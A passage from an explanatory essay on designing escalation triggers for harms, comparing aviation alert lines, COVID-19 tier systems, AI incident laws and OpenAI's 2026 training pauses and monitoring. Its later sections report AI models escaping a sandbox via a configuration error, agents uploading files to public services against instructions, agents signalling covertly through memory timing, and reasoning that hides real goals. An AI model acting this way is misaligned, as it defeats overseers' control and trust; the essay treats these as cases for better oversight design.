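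Because the baseline is so short, the lines are much easier to cross than they look. The next table assumes that yearly rates are independent and normally distributed, and that nothing has changed.

| Line | Level in the example | Chance of crossing it if the average and standard deviation are known | Same chance if they are estimated from four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 3.5 | 16% | 25% |
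| Two | 4.0 | 2.3% | 11% |
| Three | 4.5 | 0.13% | 5% |

An airline regulator who assumed that a breach of the third line was a one-in-700 event would in fact see one about every 20 years on each indicator. A longer baseline or a persistence rule would help. If the analyst knew the average and standard deviation well, three successive points above the lowest line would occur by chance only about once in 250 sets of three.

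Alert lines based on recent history can follow a deterioration upwards, like the firm's recalibrated baseline. Suppose the rate in the fifth year is 4.6, above all three lines, and the analyst then moves the four-year window forward to include it. The average rises to 3.3 and the standard deviation to 0.87, so the new lines are at about 4.1, 5.0 and 5.9. If the rate is 4.6 again in the sixth year, it crosses only the lowest line, although the system is no safer. NRC has avoided this with scrams by keeping its original limits. A regulator with a risk threshold would need to add a fixed line at the tolerated rate to ICAO's three.

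ICAO has since moved its guidance on analysing safety data into an expanded *Safety Intelligence Manual*. The latest amendment to the underlying international standards will apply from 26 November 2026, according to ICAO's *Safety management* page.

### Portugal's tiers

Portugal ran a nationwide alert system with no hysteresis in late 2020. Every two weeks, the government assigned each of the country's 308 municipalities to a tier of COVID-19 restrictions based only on reported cases per 100,000 inhabitants over the previous 14 days. The cutoffs were 240, 480 and 960. A municipality whose rate passed 240 got a curfew, compulsory teleworking and earlier closing times, and these could end at the next assessment if the rate fell back below 240.

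Moniz, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Is a tiered restrictions system an effective intervention for COVID-19 control?*, list municipalities' tiers at three successive assessments, treating the top two tiers as one because they carried the same measures. By their figures, 148 municipalities never changed tier. Forty changed at both reassessments, and 30 of those moved up and then down, or down and then up. Twenty-two were back in their original tier after four weeks.

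Chance probably explains some of these reversals. A municipality of 10,000 people with an underlying fortnightly rate of 300 cases per 100,000 would average 30 cases a fortnight, but about 11 per cent of the time it would have 23 or fewer and fall into the lowest tier. Infections come in clusters, which makes the variation larger. However, the underlying rate also changed, partly because of the restrictions. Moniz and colleagues estimate that the weekly growth rate of cases in the top tier was 0.77 times that in the lowest tier. Some of that difference may be due to chance, since a municipality enters a high tier after an unusually high count and its next count will tend to be lower. But if restrictions do work, ending an alert at the first good result can allow the original problem to return.

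California's system, which began in August 2020, was designed to tighten faster than it relaxed. *The role of the California tier system in controlling population mobility* (Schwarz, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) describes its rules. The state assessed each county weekly. A county that moved to a stricter tier normally had three days to comply. A county that qualified for a looser tier could move only after at least three weeks in its current one, and only one tier at a time, even if its figures justified more. Under Portugal's fortnightly schedule, a three-week minimum would have prevented at least the 15 reversals in which a municipality moved up and came back down two weeks later.

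### Reporting a probability instead of a verdict

All of these systems turn a count into a category. The firm could also publish the probability that the rate is excessive. With the prior it used earlier, eight incidents in a quarter give a probability of 89 per cent that the true rate is above four, and nine give 94 per cent. The verdict changes between those two counts, but the probability rises by only five percentage points. Publishing it adds no delay, although someone still has to decide which probability calls for which response.

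Mengesha and colleagues apply this approach to AI incidents. They compare two periods and ask whether exposure and harm per unit of exposure have each risen. The two answers give four possible trajectories.

| | Harm per exposure is falling | Harm per exposure is rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure is rising | Mitigating: monitor closely | Escalating: give urgent attention |
| Exposure is falling | Receding: continue the current strategy | Concentrating: protect those still exposed |

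If analysts use only their best estimates, a case near a boundary "can flip under a small perturbation". Mengesha and colleagues therefore ask the analyst for an uncertainty factor for each estimate. A factor of two means the true value has a 95 per cent chance of being between half and twice the estimate. A computer then draws many random values for harm and exposure in both periods and classifies each draw. Mengesha and colleagues also use an indifference band, which makes a draw unclassifiable if either trend is smaller than about 5 per cent, so that a trivial change can't put a case in a category.

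They tried the method on their question about chatbots and self-harm. Public figures on ChatGPT, extended to other chatbots, gave these estimates.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations in which the system encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
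| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

With an uncertainty factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the result was 58.6 per cent Mitigating, 31.6 per cent Unclassifiable and 9.8 per cent Escalating.

The 58.6 per cent figure understates the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation while their use grew. Repeating the calculation with the same inputs gives about 82 per cent for Mitigating, 14 per cent for Escalating and 4 per cent for changes within the indifference band. Mengesha and colleagues report a lower figure because they reduce the total for the four trajectories to reflect doubt about the direction of each trend. Exposure almost certainly rose, so the reduced total is roughly the Mitigating probability minus the Escalating one, or 69 per cent when calculated from unrounded values. They count the rest as unclassifiable. The adjustment makes sense as a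 warning against overconfidence, but a trigger should use the unadjusted probabilities, which they say their software also provides.

The simulation also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of bad responses. An error in the number of conversations would affect both and mostly cancel out. The result depends mainly on the shares, which Mengesha and colleagues took from OpenAI's figures on how often its models responded badly. They assumed that about 60 per cent of responses were bad until July 2025, 20 per cent in the next two months and 8 per cent from October. If other companies' chatbots improved less, harm per conversation fell by less than estimated.

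The label also doesn't measure the level of harm. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose by 1.6 million in the case that the method classifies as Mitigating. If a board limits total harm, as the firm's board did, the company could be approaching that limit, or already be past it, while its status improves. Mengesha and colleagues accept this and recommend reading the label alongside the estimates behind it.

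When the data are poor, the method returns Unclassifiable, as it did for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and investment scams that use deepfakes. This is less misleading than a status that changes with each batch of news reports, but a trigger needs a rule for it. If Unclassifiable leads to no action, a company with poor records avoids escalation. The company could instead investigate its data after two unclassifiable periods in a row, which would cost little and might make the next result easier to classify.

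## Triggers that do not wait for statistical significance

The firm's test of yearly deaths would trigger escalation only after a second death. For a harm like that, the firm needs a trigger that a single event can set off, and the main difficulty is deciding which events should count.

### When one event is enough

The usual model for such triggers is the World Health Organization's rule requiring countries to report even one case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues note that the same rule covers SARS and any new influenza that spreads among people. A health ministry that waited for a statistically significant rise in smallpox cases would miss the period in which isolating a few patients could still stop an outbreak.

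Irreversible harm lowers the probability at which a firm should act under the expected-loss rule. If missing a danger is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the firm should act once the probability of danger passes 0.01 per cent, and a single credible report is usually enough to pass that threshold. Gomez and colleagues would escalate before anyone has confirmed harm when the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see the whole path from the event to the harm. For example, a developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon but can't see what that person does next.

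When the tolerated rate is close to zero, a single-event trigger and a significance test give the same answer. One event is significant at the 5 per cent level if

1 − e^(−μ) ≤ 0.05, so μ ≤ 0.051

where μ is the tolerated number of events in the window. For a yearly window, that is one event every 19.5 years or fewer. A firm that tolerates one theft of its model's weights in a century can therefore escalate after the first theft and still meet the 5 per cent standard. The two approaches disagree about events that the firm tolerates a little more often, such as its one death in about ten years.

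A single event can also be strong evidence of a specific flaw. Suppose a developer is 99 per cent sure that its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it tests AI agents, has no hole. An agent would escape in one run in a million if there were no hole, and in one run in a thousand if there were. If an agent escapes, the odds of a hole rise a thousandfold, and the probability rises from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. In Wald's test of four incidents against eight, one extra incident only doubles the odds. The escape is much stronger evidence because it is so much less likely without a hole, and it also gives engineers something specific to look for.

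### What a single event can hide

The case against these rules is that people overreact to a vivid event and overlook harm that builds up slowly. False reports make the overreaction worse. Suppose a real theft of the firm's weights would happen once in 20 years, and its security system falsely reports one twice a year. Then only about one report in 41 is genuine, which justifies a quick check but hardly a shutdown. If staff can rule out nine in ten of the false reports within half an hour, one in five of the remaining reports is genuine, and a much stronger response is reasonable.

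Growth in use can also make a single-event trigger fire more often even though each use is as safe as before. If an event is expected 0.05 times a year and use grows twentyfold, the expected count rises to one a year, and the trigger fires in 63 per cent of years. If the limit applies to each use rather than to total harm, the firm then has to move the event from its single-event list to a rate test.

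Slow accumulation is the more serious problem. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which users prompted to make sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. They say one image might score two or three on a five-level severity scale, but the pattern across millions scores four or five. A rule that assessed each image separately could miss the pattern.

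### What the law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, a single "serious incident" creates a duty to report. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice also commit to reporting serious cybersecurity breaches that involve their models, including theft of the weights, within five days.

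California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses the term "critical safety incident". It counts harm as catastrophic when an incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage. New York's RAISE Act also applies to individual incidents, and gives large developers 72 hours to report them.

These laws contain many single-event triggers and no rate trigger. Gomez and colleagues, who assessed the rules as they stood in April 2026, found no AI framework that responds to an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm. The laws also mostly require reports rather than restrictions on a system. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* calls for SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. That would help developers notice events, but it would not set a tolerated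 rate.

The EU's rules for financial firms, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), come closer. They use several numerical thresholds for computer failures and attacks:

| What the firm measures | Threshold |
|---|---|
| People affected | More than 10% of users, or 100,000 clients |
| Duration | More than 24 hours |
| Geographical spread | Two or more EU member states |
| Financial impact | More than €100,000 |

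Firms must also combine incidents that share a root cause. If one faulty component causes four outages that each affect 30,000 different clients, no single outage reaches the threshold of 100,000, but together they affect 120,000. SB 53 has no such provision, so four incidents that killed 15 people each would all stay below its limit of 50.

DORA's thresholds are based on the size of an incident or a group of incidents, so a bank can apply them quickly, without testing whether the incidents exceed what chance would produce. But a bank's system could be getting worse without ever reaching a threshold if its many failures are small and unrelated.

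### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues designed a procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor applies eight criteria in order:

1. AI was a cause of the incident.
2. The incident is within scope (existing laws may exclude military uses, for example).
3. It belongs to a short list that needs immediate escalation: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of weights, or a developer's loss of control.
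4. It shares a root cause with earlier incidents, in which case the assessor treats them as a group.
5. It caused a recognised kind of harm, and the harm was severe or catastrophic.
6. Containing it requires cooperation across borders.
7. It did permanent damage in one country that affects others.
8. It was a near miss that exposed a weakness other systems may share.

For each of ten incidents, they then asked whether the procedure would have led to escalation, at which step, and based on what evidence available at the time. They also varied details such as the number of countries affected.

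| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-sponsored cyber-espionage using Claude; the Grok images; psychological harm to chatbot users; two Russian influence operations, one of which planted false material for AI models to learn from |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an AI agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed AI's role; military targeting, as out of scope; a school shooting before which OpenAI allegedly failed to pass on warning signs |

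The procedure worked best for sudden, severe incidents with a clear AI cause. The results for slow harms are less certain. The Grok images and the psychological harm each scored three in several categories but did not reach four in any. The scale had no way to combine scores across categories, so the decision to escalate these two cases seems to have depended on judgement.

Gomez and colleagues tested their own framework and decided for themselves which results were correct. They acknowledge that ten incidents can't represent every risk and that other assessors might decide differently. They also chose only incidents already known to be serious or suspicious, so the exercise can't show how often the procedure would raise a false alarm. A fairer test would give independent assessors a mixture of serious and trivial reports, without telling them how each one turned out.

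The exercise is more persuasive as a critique of existing rules, because readers can check its four patterns of missed incidents against the laws themselves:

- Some rules require confirmed harm. On the paper's reading of SB 53, stolen weights count only after they have led to death, injury or property damage. The law's one trigger without confirmed harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls.
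- Most rules assess incidents one at a time, so they miss harm that accumulates.
- Some thresholds are impractical to test. A developer can't easily establish within days whether an incident infringed a fundamental right. SB 53's figures are clear, but a breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 users would fall below them.
- Rules that look for separate events can't handle standing harms, which have no clear beginning or end.

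For standing harms, Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring against tolerances. Developers would first agree on categories, because the ones they report overlap only partly. OpenAI reports "risk factors for psychosis, mania, and suicidal ideation", while Anthropic reports "disempowerment potential". Developers would then measure the agreed categories continuously and escalate when a measurement spikes, keeps rising or crosses a set limit.

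Random variation is relatively small at this scale. If OpenAI's figure of 500,000 users a week varied like a Poisson count, its standard deviation would be about 700, and a rise of 1,200 people, or a quarter of 1 per cent, would be significant at the 5 per cent level. A plain significance test would trigger escalation over trivial changes, and a small revision to the software that identifies these users could easily cause one. The tolerance has to specify how large a rise matters, such as 10 per cent, and developers have to keep the definition of these users fixed. Gomez and colleagues warn that public records of AI incidents are too sparse for good baselines, so this kind of monitoring depends on data that developers hold.

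### What set off the pauses of 2026

OpenAI has paused work on its most capable models twice. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) attributes the first pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might have "Critical" cybersecurity capability. Immediately after the attack, the company stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

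One of these causes was an event and the other was a capability threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. OpenAI cited no incident rate in its explanation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That may describe a pattern across several models, but it gives no figure to compare with a limit.

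OpenAI paused training a second time because of a single event on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own research environment. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected the environment to the outside, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found. It restarted training on 1 October without live internet access, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

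This is good evidence for acting on a single event. The search that followed the escape found that the underlying weakness was widespread, even though one escape could not show how often escapes happen. OpenAI could have run that search without waiting for an escape.

OpenAI now has enough records to look at frequency as well. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI could tell whether the problem was growing by dividing the number of such episodes by the number of runs in which agents could have caused them. The number of organisations told isn't enough to show growth, because a review of old records found many of the cases at once.

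Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said it had decided this independently of any safety incident, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). By that account, neither an incident count nor a single event triggered the delay.

### What starts and ends a pause now

Under OpenAI's August rules, the company's monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This gives staff a short time to dismiss false reports before the activity stops, which avoids the main weakness of a single-event trigger. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computation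 it covers.

The company now stops a training job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that before a model produces an answer, the software running it requests permission from a central service called Control Room, which denies the request if someone has stopped the job. A stop takes effect within 35 seconds. In frontier research, every request also fails if Control Room fails, whereas in September the failure of the stop mechanism left the run going for hours.

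Restarting depends on evidence about safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and from there to public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats full safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptable) as an aspiration.

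On 30 November OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each capability threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies.

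Statistics would be useful for judging whether monitoring is reliable. Suppose a reliable monitor may miss at most one escape in 100. By the rule of three, it would have to catch about 300 staged escapes in a row to show this with 95 per cent confidence. Real escapes might differ from staged ones, but the standard would at least include a number that outsiders could check.

### A combined design

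The firm can use each kind of trigger for the harms that suit it.

| Part | What fires it | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Named events | One death linked to the system's advice, or one theft of its weights | An investigation the same day; after a theft, an immediate block on access |
| Clusters | Ten recorded incidents with a shared cause within six months | Withdrawal of the faulty component |
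| Rate test | Too many separate episodes in a quarter | An investigation of the whole system |
| Human review | A credible concern from any employee | Whatever the reviewer considers necessary, up to suspension |

The firm needs both the rate test and the limit on cluster size. In the earlier example of incidents that come in bursts, the firm averaged 2.2 bursts a quarter and 1.8 incidents per burst. If it counts each burst as one episode, the trigger is six episodes in a quarter and the false alarm rate is 2.5 per cent. If bursts become twice as common, the test detects the change in 28 per cent of quarters, compared with 21 per cent when the firm counted incidents. This count leaves out the size of each burst, which the limit of ten incidents per cluster covers.

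Before adopting the design, the firm should calculate how often it would raise an alarm if every risk were exactly at its tolerated level. In a year, there is a 10 per cent chance of a death, about a 9.5 per cent chance that the quarterly rate test fires, and, if burst sizes follow the pattern in the example, about a 3.5 per cent chance of a cluster of ten. If the three are treated as independent, the chance of at least one alarm in a year is 21 per cent, or roughly one year in five. That seems acceptable if alarms lead to investigations, but it would be far too high if each one led to a suspension.

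Reviewers should be able to escalate before a written trigger is met, but not to cancel a trigger. If they could cancel triggers, a manager could dismiss every alarm as a special case. OpenAI's process for disclosing misalignment has some of the right features. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can flag a case, and one who is overruled can take it to senior leadership. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. The process covers disclosure, so a developer would need to give reviewers similar powers over pauses.

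The incidents that OpenAI disclosed under this process also show why clustering matters. Models uploaded material to public file-hosting services in October and again in January, without asking the user. In another case, agents working together uploaded a workbook to such services despite instructions to use only local files. Each incident looks minor alone, but together they suggest that models treat public hosting as an ordinary way to get a task done, which a developer could investigate as one problem.

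### Where the combined design can fail

No trigger can respond to an event that nobody notices. OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped in the Hugging Face incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Better monitoring inside companies would still miss some events. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, point out that some state influence campaigns produced no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence services and journalists found them, so a developer needs a way to receive reports from outside.

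Monitoring may also get harder as models become more capable, a pattern OpenAI has itself found. OpenAI's system examines a model's available reasoning as well as its actions, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real goals.

A list of named events will be incomplete. In OpenAI's tests, agents in separate environments exchanged information through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory, without any network connection. A trigger for "an unauthorised network connection" would have missed this. Broader wording, such as "any communication between isolated agents", would cover this, but it would also lead to more disputes about whether an event counts.

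Clustering incidents requires knowing their cause, which can take weeks to establish. It also lets a company manipulate the result. The company can avoid triggering the rate test by treating incidents as one episode, or stay below the cluster limit by treating them as separate. It can prevent this by counting similar incidents separately in the rate test and together towards the cluster limit until investigators establish the cause. This default produces some extra false alarms.

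Harm can also build up across companies. If ten firms each tolerate four recorded severe incidents a quarter, the public may experience 40 while every firm stays within its limit. Detecting or limiting that total would require shared definitions, pooled data and a body with authority over all ten firms.

The last weakness is that companies still decide whether to obey their own triggers. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations of its safety advisers, with oversight from a board committee. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and uses this to argue for common standards. A company that obeys its rule when a pause delays it by 11 days may not obey it when the delay would be six months, unless someone outside the company can enforce the rule.
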